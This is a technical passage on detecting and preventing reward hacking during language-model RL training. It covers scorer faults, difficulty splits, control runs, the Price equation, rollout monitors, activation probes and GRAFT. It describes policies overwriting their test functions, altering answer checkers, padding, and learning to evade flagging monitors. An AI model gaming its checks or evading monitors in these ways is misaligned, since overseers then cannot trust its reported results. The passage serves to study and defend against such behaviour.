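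Independent measures also have faults. Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands, so 114.200 means 114,200, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos's scorer read it as 114.2. On one model's mathematics test, six answers used this notation, and the scorer wrongly marked five of them incorrect. This changed accuracy by less than half a point. If the scorer had been part of a reward, it would have penalised the policy for writing numbers the Greek way, and an evaluation that used the same code would not have revealed the error.

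They noticed another fault only because they measured the starting model again. It failed to write the requested answer line on 24% of questions in the original test, but on only 1.1% in the new one. In the new test, a default setting had switched off the model's reasoning without an error message. If they had tested only the trained models under the new setting, they would have attributed a large improvement to training. The starting model should therefore be tested with the same code as each checkpoint, ideally on the same day.

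### Splitting by difficulty

An average over all questions can hide a policy that gives up on the hard ones, as it did under the doubled Brier penalty.

The developer should group the questions by difficulty before training and keep the groups fixed. If the current policy's success rate defines difficulty, a question that the policy no longer attempts moves from "medium" to "hard", which inflates accuracy on the remaining medium questions.

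Sorting can also create a false alarm. Suppose the starting model has a 50% chance of solving a question and solves it in all four attempts, which happens one time in 16. The question goes into the easy group with a measured success rate of 100%, which later falls to about 50% even if the model hasn't changed. Questions like this make accuracy on the easy group appear to decline, while questions the model failed by chance make accuracy on the hard group appear to improve. Using one set of attempts to sort the questions and another to measure the starting accuracy avoids this problem.

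Results from smaller groups of questions are also noisier. With 500 separate questions at each checkpoint, a fall from 0.40 to 0.30 is about 3.3 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. With 50, the same fall is about one standard error and could easily be chance. Using the same questions at every checkpoint usually reduces this noise.

### Length, entropy and other warning signs

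The remaining measurements are cheap because the training program already has most of the data. Each can reveal some exploits and miss others.

| Measurement | What a change can reveal | Possible false alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | Padding, or reasoning that has disappeared | Useful extra reasoning, or less redundancy | A verbal tic, or filler of the usual length |
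| Entropy of token probabilities | Repetition or a stock answer | A policy that has become more certain because it has learned | Padding in varied words |
| Abstention rate | Giving up on hard questions | Sensible refusals when evidence is missing | Worthless answers that don't look like refusals |
| Tool calls per rollout | Needless calls, or tools falling out of use | A policy that no longer needs the tool | Calls whose results the policy ignores |
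| Distance from the starting model | A sudden change in behaviour | Large but genuine improvement | A small habit that the scorer overrates |

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a training run in which response length was more informative than reward. A Qwen3 model was rewarded for choosing the better of two research ideas and for using the right format. Near step 24,000, its responses became much longer and its reward dropped. Length then fell to nine tokens and stayed there, while the reward recovered to about its earlier level. The model was now writing only the tokens needed to earn the two rewards, with no reasoning, which the paper calls reward hacking. If its choices were as good as before, though, the model had lost only its explanations, and whether that matters depends on why the developer wanted the reasoning.

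An upper limit on response length would miss some collapses. Kirouane and Petrocheilos planned to stop a run if responses exceeded twice their original length. That rule would probably have detected the growth near step 24,000, but not the shrinking responses under the 200-token brevity bonus. Their other stopping conditions were a collapse in entropy, a reward term that reached its maximum early, and a reward that rose while more answers lacked the requested final line. None of these conditions occurred in their final runs.

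A count of repeated text, intended to detect padding, can simply track length. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tried three definitions of looping, and all three mostly measured how much the model wrote. Dividing by length did not solve the problem. They redefined or dropped any measure of behaviour whose correlation with length was 0.6 or more in either direction. This eliminated three of their original seven measures, including one that had shown an apparent 29-fold reduction in looping after fine-tuning.

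Repetition can also be useful. When the researchers discouraged repeated text during generation, the original model's accuracy barely changed, but the fine-tuned model's fell by 9.7 percentage points. They concluded that the fine-tuned model's repetition was part of its reasoning. The restriction may also have stopped the model from reusing numbers or words it needed. In either case, it would have been wrong to treat every repeated phrase as gaming.

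Distance from the starting model has a different weakness, which is that a policy can exploit a superficial feature without moving far by the usual KL measure, as Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking. Suppose the starting model praises the user's question in 10% of its responses, and the trained policy does so every time but otherwise writes as before. The KL divergence is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3 per response. Spread over 500 tokens, that is less than 0.005 per token, which a developer would hardly notice on a graph. Wang and colleagues also compare tracking individual features, such as length, to "whack-a-mole", because each measurement detects only the kind of exploit that someone thought to look for.

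### Variation between runs

Changing the random seed can alter a run's result as much as changing the reward can. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a Qwen model three times, changing only the seed. The models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a set of Greek reasoning tests, and failed to write the requested answer line on 10%, 41% and 3% of questions. A developer who had also changed the reward between the first two runs could easily have blamed the new reward for the worse results.

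These runs used supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning may vary more or less. The calculation of how many runs a comparison needs is the same, however. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With the measured σ of 4.4 percentage points, a difference of 6.3 points requires about 11 runs per version, and a difference of 3.2 points requires about 40. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could not afford either. A steady decline across many checkpoints of one run is a different kind of evidence, but it still can't show that a particular reward term caused the decline.

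### Control runs

To test whether a reward term caused a change, a developer can train again without that term and keep everything else the same. Another control assigns rewards at random, which shows how much of the change comes from the training procedure or the measurement. Random rewards produced large gains on MATH-500 for one Qwen model, so an improvement over the starting model doesn't by itself show that the reward caused it.

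Kirouane and Petrocheilos used both kinds of control after supervised fine-tuning. They ran four versions of GRPO from the same fine-tuned Qwen model on 2,000 prompts, with the same seed, data order and hardware. The basic reward covered correctness, format and finishing within the limit. A second version added a term for reasoning in the language of the question, and a third also rewarded obeying an explicit instruction to use the other language.

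| Reward | No answer line (%) | Answer leaked into reasoning (%) | Obeyed instruction to reason in English (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.1 | 3.53 | 44.8 | 73.7 |
| Random | 22.1 | 3.61 | 44.1 | 74.0 |
| Basic | 2.5 | 0.00 | 48.8 | 77.2 |
| Basic + language | 5.6 | 0.04 | 45.9 | 77.2 |
| Basic + language + instruction | 2.8 | 0.02 | 53.9 | 77.0 |

The researchers had decided in advance to withdraw any result that the random-reward run matched. That run matched none of the large improvements in format, which is good evidence that the chosen rewards produced them. The researchers did not claim an improvement in accuracy, because the measured gain was smaller than the 7.7-point spread between seeds.

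The control does not show which of the basic terms fixed the format. The correctness term was computed from the answer on the requested line, so it may have trained the policy to write that line even without a format bonus. A run without the format term would have tested this.

Even without the language term, the model reasoned almost entirely in Greek on Greek questions (98.2% of its reasoning, compared with 98.0% with the term). The run with the term omitted the answer line more often and was less likely to follow the instruction to reason in English. These drawbacks are small and may be noise, since each version had only one run, but the experiment gives no reason to keep the term in this setting.

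Another kind of control combines the trained policy with the original one. Search agents can gain up to 32 percentage points in accuracy from reinforcement learning, but the gain alone doesn't show whether they have learned to search better. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) divided an agent's work into reasoning, deciding whether to search, writing search queries and extracting the final answer. It assigned each of these four roles to either the trained or the original policy, and the two policies produced rollouts together. It tested all 16 assignments and gave each role a Shapley value, which is the average improvement from switching that role to the trained policy, taken over every order in which the roles could be switched.

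Suppose an agent has two roles, answer extraction and query writing. Its accuracy is 20% with neither role trained, 30% with only extraction trained, 24% with only query writing trained and 36% with both trained. Switching extraction to its trained version adds 10 points if it is switched first and 12 if it is switched second, so its Shapley value is the average, 11. The value for query writing is (4 + 6) / 2 = 5, and the two values add up to the total gain of 16 points.

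In the real agents, query writing never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. Answer extraction accounted for a larger share in larger models and in those that already wrote well-formed answers. A developer could therefore mistake better answer extraction for better searching and credit the wrong reward term. This isn't evidence of gaming, since extracting an answer well is useful.

### Testing a reward before training

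A developer can find many exploits before any training by writing a bad response and checking its score. Gao and colleagues, for instance, could have padded a correct solution and scored it before their run instead of after it.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested their draft reward with 28 such attacks. Some responses contained only an answer line. Others contained fluent Greek with no calculation, including a version ten times as long. Others listed many answers, hid English in code blocks, stopped in the middle of a number or exploited the Greek number format. In pairs of responses where one followed the language instruction and the other did not, the one that did not had to score lower. The attacks revealed three exploits in the draft, including one in which a fluent response with no calculation received full marks.

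In response, the behaviour terms were changed to add reward only if the reasoning contained an intermediate value other than the final answer. This is better than requiring a minimum length, which filler would satisfy, but a policy could still meet the requirement by writing an irrelevant number.

Tests of finished responses cannot detect every fault in the training program. In a pilot run, the reward function never received the language instructions, so the term for obeying them was always zero. The program reported no error and trained a different version from the one intended. Kirouane and Petrocheilos added checks that the prompts contained instructions and that the instructions reached the reward function. They also stored every rollout with its score on each term so they could trace a suspicious number back to the text that produced it.

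A list of attacks includes only those its writers can imagine. Developers can extend it by scoring a large sample of the starting model's responses and reading the worst of those that score well. This sample is especially useful because, as Lyu and colleagues found, an exploit tends to spread first if the starting model already produces it often. Both tests will still miss exploits that appear only after many updates.

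### The Price equation

Logs show that a habit has become more common, and controls can help identify the reward responsible. A calculation from evolutionary biology connects this increase to how a training update changes the probabilities of individual outputs. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies this calculation to language models. The paper defines a trait as any measurable property of a model's outputs, and uses "hitchhiking" for cases where training makes a trait more or less common although the reward doesn't target it.

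Let s be the trait score of an output, such as 1 if it contains a heading and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the factor by which an update changes the output's probability:

ω = new probability / old probability.

The new average of the trait is the sum of new probability × s over all outputs. Replacing each new probability with old probability × ω turns this into the average of ω × s under the old policy, so

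change in average trait = average(ω × s) − average(s).

The new probabilities must add up to 1, so the average of ω under the old policy is also 1. Multiplying the last term by it changes nothing:

change in average trait = average(ω × s) − average(ω) × average(s) = covariance(ω, s).

This is the Price equation for a trait whose score depends only on the text. A trait becomes more common if outputs that have it gain more probability on average than outputs that don't, whatever the reason.

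Suppose a policy can give four outputs to a prompt and the reward depends only on correctness. An update multiplies the probability of each correct output by 1.2 and that of each wrong output by 0.8.

| Output | Old probability | ω | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with heading | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| Correct, no heading | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Wrong, with heading | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
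| Wrong, no heading | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

The share of outputs with a heading rises from 0.50 to 0.56. The covariance gives the same change, 0.40 × 1.2 + 0.10 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.50 = 0.06. Rewarding correctness also made headings more common, because four fifths of the correct outputs had one and only a fifth of the wrong outputs did.

Now suppose the four factors are 1.3, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.75. The share of correct outputs still rises from 0.50 to 0.60, but the share with headings rises to 0.62. Among correct outputs, the share with headings rises from 80% to 87%, whereas it stayed at 80% in the original update. Among wrong outputs, it rises from 20% to 25%. The rise in correctness can't explain these increases within each group, so the developer should check whether the scorer favours headings. Headings could also have become more common because they accompany some other quality that the reward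 measures, or because the policy learned to use them on other prompts.

A real model has too many possible outputs to list, so Soubki and colleagues sample responses from the old policy, score each for the trait, and compute each response's probability under both the old and new policies. The covariance across the sample estimates the change in the trait's frequency. They repeat this for each update and add up the estimates, then compare the total with the trait's frequency in newly sampled responses.

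### Learning to follow wrong hints

To test the method, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggestion of one of the four options, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90%, and also trained a model without suggestions. Each version had three runs of 100 updates.

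The models then answered 512 other questions, each asked twice with a different wrong answer suggested each time. The effect of a suggestion was measured as how much more often a model chose a wrong answer when the prompt suggested it than when the prompt suggested the other one. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. The effect stayed near zero in models trained with no suggestions, or with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time.

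Following the suggestions raises the reward for a model that struggles with arithmetic, because they are right half the time and a random guess among four options is right only 25% of the time. The reward measured correct answers accurately, but the training questions allowed the policy to earn it without calculating. Wrong suggestions on the held-out questions exposed the policy's habit of following them, which suggestions as reliable as those in training would have hidden.

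The Price equation's estimate of the final change was within 0.033 of the measured change for every version, so sampling works well enough to use the equation on a small model. The agreement isn't evidence for the equation, which follows from the definitions, and it doesn't show what in the reward or data caused the reweighting.

Soubki and colleagues also tracked features inside a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model as it trained on GSM8K. An internal feature's score for a given text can change when the model's parameters change, which adds another term, the average of ω × the change in s, to the equation. They avoided this by training only the layers after the one they measured, which may be impractical in ordinary training. Across 15 features and 20 updates, the predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally became stronger.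 Most of the change happened within about five updates, but accuracy continued to improve after that.

### What the equation leaves out

The Price equation accounts for changes that have already happened. To predict the next update, a developer would need to know ω in advance. The correlation between a trait and the reward roughly indicates the direction of the change, but it can shift during training. The equation also requires choosing a trait and a way to score it. If no sampled response has the trait, the estimated change is zero, even if the policy occasionally produces the trait and will later learn to exploit it.

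Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward. The penalty would be another shaping term, and if the trait score is only a proxy, the policy could learn to avoid detection while keeping the trait. A developer who trains against the score can no longer use it as an independent measure of the trait.

Trait Selection Decomposition, Apollo Research's framework for measuring training pressures, is meant to explain why a trait becomes more likely. Apollo developed it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and introduced it on December 3, 2026, after tests on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The researchers want to replace the mostly qualitative arguments about how training produces misaligned behaviour with measurements, so that developers can change the pressure responsible instead of suppressing the behaviour afterwards.

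## Detecting gaming with monitors, activation probes and forecasts

Averages over a run, such as the numerical warning signs and the Price equation, can show that a policy's behaviour has changed, but not which rollouts involve gaming. Some detectors identify those rollouts from their text or from the policy's internal state as it writes. Others forecast, before a run starts, when gaming will take over.

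| Detector | What goes in | What comes out | How researchers measure error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that reads rollouts | The task and the full response, including tool calls | A probability that the response involves gaming | Missed cases and false alarms on labelled responses |
| A classifier on activations | Numbers computed inside the policy for each token | A probability per token, averaged over the response | Agreement with a judge that reads the answer |
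| A forecast | Records of small runs, the starting model's behaviour and the planned settings | A range of steps at which gaming may take over | The gap between the predicted and actual step |

### Models that read rollouts

The simplest monitor is a second language model with written instructions. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) converted eleven public datasets on reward hacking to one format, with 92,761 entries in total. It tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 responses from six of these datasets, about half of them hacks. Each model gave a probability from 0 to 100 that a response was a hack, and a score of 50 or more counted as a flag. AUROC measures how well these scores rank hacks above clean responses.

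| Monitor | AUROC | Clean responses flagged (%) | Accuracy on tool-use datasets (%) | Accuracy on the other datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5 | 80.2 | 96.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2 | 82.5 | 95.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4 | 81.2 | 91.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2 | 76.2 | 88.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3 | 83.0 | 73.6 |

(The sixth model, Grok 4.1 Fast, became unavailable before the tests were complete.)

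The four stronger monitors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of long tool-use rollouts, MALT and TRACE, than on the other datasets. Most of the drop came from missed hacks, as the share of hacks the monitors caught fell by 25 to 28 points. These two datasets also differ from the others in their tasks, length and mix of exploits, so tool use may not be the cause. But an agent's training rollouts are probably more like these datasets than like short question-and-answer tasks.

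The test also makes flags look more trustworthy than they would be early in a run, when gaming is rare. Judging by its scores, Qwen 3.5 Flash caught about 90% of the hacks. If 100 of 10,000 rollouts were hacks, it would correctly flag about 90 of them, but it would also flag 3.5% of the 9,900 clean rollouts, or about 350. About four in five flags would then be false, compared with about one in 27 if half the rollouts were hacks. A developer can allow for this by first measuring how often the monitor flags the starting model, then looking for a rise above that rate during training.

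Fine-tuning a detector doesn't reliably improve it on unfamiliar data. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B as a detector six times, each time leaving out a different one of six datasets and testing on it. The average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, with gains on five datasets. On the sixth, School of Reward Hacks, it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. That dataset is the most like a gamed proxy, because its tasks state a crude scoring rule, such as counting positive words, which the hacked responses satisfy without doing the task well.

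Reinforcement learning avoided that drop. School of Reward Hacks was again held out of training, and the detector's reward was one minus the Brier penalty on its stated probability. Its AUROC on the held-out dataset rose from 0.862 to 0.879, which was not a statistically significant gain. Question-answering policies trained on the Brier score alone had learned to write worthless answers. The score is safer here because the detector cannot change whether the response it judges is a hack.

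A monitor's performance also depends on which text it is shown. Removing the policy's reasoning from the transcript raised Qwen3.5-4B's AUROC from 0.779 to 0.849, but on a smaller sample it lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's from 0.977 to 0.950. A developer who changes the monitor or its input needs to test the combination again.

### Classifiers on internal activations

For every token, each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers called activations. A classifier can use them to estimate whether a response is a hack before the model has finished writing it. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built such a monitor for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families:

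1. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on ordinary instructions and another on School of Reward Hacks, then recorded activations from both copies in the last four layers.
2. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations as a set of features, only a few of which are active at once.
3. They compressed these features and trained a linear classifier to tell the two copies apart, which gives a probability of hacking for every token.
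4. They averaged the probabilities over the tokens and then over the layers. If the four layers average 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the response scores 0.55, just above the threshold of 0.5 for a flag.

To test transfer, they applied the monitor to copies it had not been trained on, which were fine-tuned on mixtures containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. They compared its flags with GPT-4o's labels for the finished answers, using F1, which falls with both missed hacks and false alarms. F1 on these copies ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, and the lowest score was for the Llama copy with 5% hacking examples. On the copies fine-tuned only on hacking examples, F1 was 0.96 for Llama, 0.90 for Falcon and 0.78 for Qwen. The Qwen score was lower than on any of the Qwen mixtures, even though the monitor had been trained on the copy with only hacking examples.

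This is transfer between blends of the same two datasets, which is much easier than transfer to a new exploit. The labels are also crude, because every token from the hack-trained copy counted as hacking, even in honest answers. The classifier may therefore partly detect the fine-tuning instead of the behaviour. The comparison with GPT-4o reduces this concern but doesn't remove it, because hack-trained copies do often hack.

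When the signal appears in a response depends on the model. Wilhelm and colleagues tracked it through reasoning of 64 to 512 tokens. In Llama it was strongest near the start and then faded, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon it came late when the training data contained few hacking examples and was spread more evenly when there were many. A rule for stopping Llama responses early could therefore miss hacking in Qwen. The experiment measured timing only within a response, so it does not show that activations would reveal gaming at an earlier training step than the text would.

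A detector's accuracy can fall once the policy starts to change. In a benchmark of interventions on Qwen3-4B, researchers trained a simpler activation classifier, or probe, that reached an AUROC of 0.99 on held-out examples. They set its threshold to flag 5% of clean responses, which should make it about 95% accurate. During reinforcement learning with a penalty for flagged responses, its accuracy was only 80%.

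*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to look for hacking that the written reasoning doesn't reveal.

### Forecasting when gaming takes over

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, try to predict the onset of hacking, which they define as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. Their simulator contains no language model. For each training problem, it stores the probability that a rollout is correct, a hack or something else. One simulated training step works as follows:

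1. The planned settings determine which problems come up and how many rollouts each one gets.
2. The simulator draws outcomes at random from the stored probabilities.
3. It compares the reward for each outcome with the others on the same problem, as GRPO does.
4. It shifts the probabilities on every problem, including those outside the batch, by amounts learned from real runs.

The last step lets a hack that succeeds on one problem become more common on others, as it can in a real model. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a range of possible onsets.

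Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B on LeetCode programming problems, then forecast the onset for the larger Qwen3-4B under eight plans that varied the order of problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. When they used five real runs of the same plan to predict five others, the error was 23.5%, which shows how much the onset varies by chance. The forecasts also ranked the plans better than the real runs did, with a correlation of 0.85 against 0.67.

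One of the eight plans has zero error under both methods, most likely because hacking never became dominant and the onset defaulted to the final step. Without that plan, the errors rise to 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the other method, so the simulator is still more accurate.

The ten small runs used about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for an average run of the larger model. That total excludes estimating the starting probabilities, for which Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems. This came to about a million responses, roughly 20 times as many as a typical run of the larger model generates. Forecasting therefore makes most sense for a developer who wants to compare many plans for the same starting model.

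They used it to choose the order of training problems. They designed several orders by hand, picked the four with the latest predicted onsets and trained with them. Hacking took 96.6% more training steps on average to become dominant than under four standard orders. Almost half of the rollouts can be hacks before that point, but the share of correct, unhacked solutions before it was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

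Starting with easy problems led to an earlier onset of hacking than many other orders did, perhaps because it left the hard problems, where few correct solutions compete with the hack, until late in training. Using more rollouts per problem also led to an earlier onset. If one response in 1,000 is a hack, the chance that a group contains at least one is 1.6% for a group of 16 and 6.2% for a group of 64. The starting rate of hacking did not determine the onset by itself. This qualifies the finding by Lyu and colleagues that the most available exploit usually spreads first, because their finding is about which exploit spreads first, not how soon it spreads.

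### What to do with a flag

The safest way to use a flag is to inspect the flagged rollout, because the detector stays out of training and can still serve as an independent measure. But inspection is slow. A run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts per step produces 51,200 rollouts. If 1% of these were hacks, Qwen 3.5 Flash would flag about 2,200 rollouts, so a developer would have to read a sample.

The alternatives act on the flag automatically. The benchmark on Qwen3-4B compares two of them: discarding a flagged rollout and penalising it. The model worked on LeetCode problems, and a loophole let it replace the function that tested its code. Before training, it used or tried to use the loophole in 0.09% of responses. After 200 training steps without intervention, it hacked in about 79% of test responses. Each intervention had three runs.

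| Monitor | Flagged rollouts penalised | Flagged rollouts discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 0% hacks | 0.9% hacks |
| Probe | No run learned to hack | One run in three learned to hack |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | Hacking mostly suppressed, but weaker coding | Two runs in three learned to hack, with weaker coding |

Penalties suppressed hacking more reliably, but discarding harmed learning slightly less, with models solving about 2.3 percentage points more problems at equal monitor accuracy. During training, the judge classified only about half of the rollouts correctly, but it caught 85 to 95% of the hacks, and most of its errors were flagging legitimate code. With a perfect monitor, both methods produced models that programmed better than those trained without the loophole. The researchers could not explain this result.

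Each method has a characteristic failure. If a monitor discards most of the batch, the few hacks it misses make up a large share of what remains. A penalty can fail by being too small. In the benchmark, passing the tests earned 3 points, correct formatting earned 0.5, and a flag cost 3. With a monitor that caught 90% of the hacks, a hack earned on average

0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8,

which is more than the 0.5 for an honest wrong answer. One of the three runs in this setting learned to hack. If hacking gains G points and the monitor catches a share q of the hacks, the penalty has to exceed G/q, or 3.33 here. (This ignores false alarms, which become more costly as the penalty grows.)

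Penalising flags can also teach a policy to escape detection.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAFT, a method designed to avoid creating that incentive. GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged and uses the flag to decide which parameters to update. It freezes the original model and trains only two small sets of new neurons. Unflagged rollouts update both sets, while flagged rollouts update only the second, at double strength to keep the total update about the same size. After training, the developer deletes the second set, which ideally removes the hacking too. Some additional training uses only the first set, so that the model still works after the deletion.

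The GRAFT experiments used Qwen3-8B and arithmetic puzzles in which the model could alter the code that checked its answer. The monitor recognised only one of three kinds of hack. A model trained with a penalty still hacked in about 26% of responses. With GRAFT, the rate reached 38% before the deletion and fell to 1.6% after it, compared with 4.7% for the starting model. The final model's solve rate was 16 points higher than the starting model's according to the paper's text, and 19 points higher according to one of its tables. Training both sets on every rollout and then deleting one left a hacking rate of about 22%, so most of the effect came from separating the updates.

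Models trained with GRAFT often learned the intended task less well than models trained with a penalty, perhaps because some useful skills ended up in the deleted neurons. GRAFT also cannot teach a task if every rollout is a hack, because there are no honest attempts to reinforce. In a variant of the puzzles where only half of the prompts allowed hacking, it did no better than inoculation prompting, which asks for or permits the hack during training and removes that instruction afterwards.

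### Coding exploits and shaping terms

SimHack and the intervention benchmark tested only coding exploits. Both gave a small reward for code that compiled or was correctly formatted, but the policies gamed the tests rather than this reward. School of Reward Hacks, which supplied the activation monitor's hacking examples, does include crude proxies. In RH-Detect, 2,261 of the 5,021 responses concern style gaming, such as padding. The two best monitors classified about 95% of these correctly, but nearly all of them came from models that researchers had prompted to hack, often showing them the scoring rule.

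Only GRAFT was tested on policies that learned to collect small added rewards. Ward and colleagues trained a 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 model on six toy tasks, five of which included such a reward. In one, a correct answer earned 1, and on some questions each intensifier, such as "actually", earned another 0.1 even if the answer was wrong. The monitor again missed some forms of the behaviour. Averaged over the six tasks, penalising or discarding flagged rollouts left frequent hacking that the monitor could not flag, and GRAFT left the least. But GRAFT's additional training in these tasks also penalised flagged rollouts, so the comparison doesn't fully separate GRAFT from penalising. In an addition task, reversing which words the monitor recognised raised GRAFT's hacking rate to about 60%.

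Those bonuses also differ from most shaping terms in that they reward intensifiers, which no developer wants. A format or tool bonus rewards something the developer does want, so a monitor has to separate useful instances from empty ones. An answer in the right tags looks legitimate unless the monitor also checks whether the work was done. The developer should therefore give a monitor model the reward formula and a description of the intended behaviour, then test it on matched pairs, such as a crop that shows the needed detail and one that doesn't. For some exploits, a simple rule takes less compute and is more reliable. For example, a few lines of code can detect a program that contains only comments.

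Other kinds of gaming cannot be detected from a single rollout. A model that answers "Unknown" with zero confidence may be responding honestly to a hard question, so measurements split by question difficulty give a better first warning that a model is giving up than any of the monitors.

A forecast could in principle cover shaping terms, since SimHack's categories are adjustable. A developer could change the categories to correct answers, wrong answers that earn the bonus, and everything else. The developer would need new small runs with the same shaping term, because the learned shifts describe how one particular exploit spreads.
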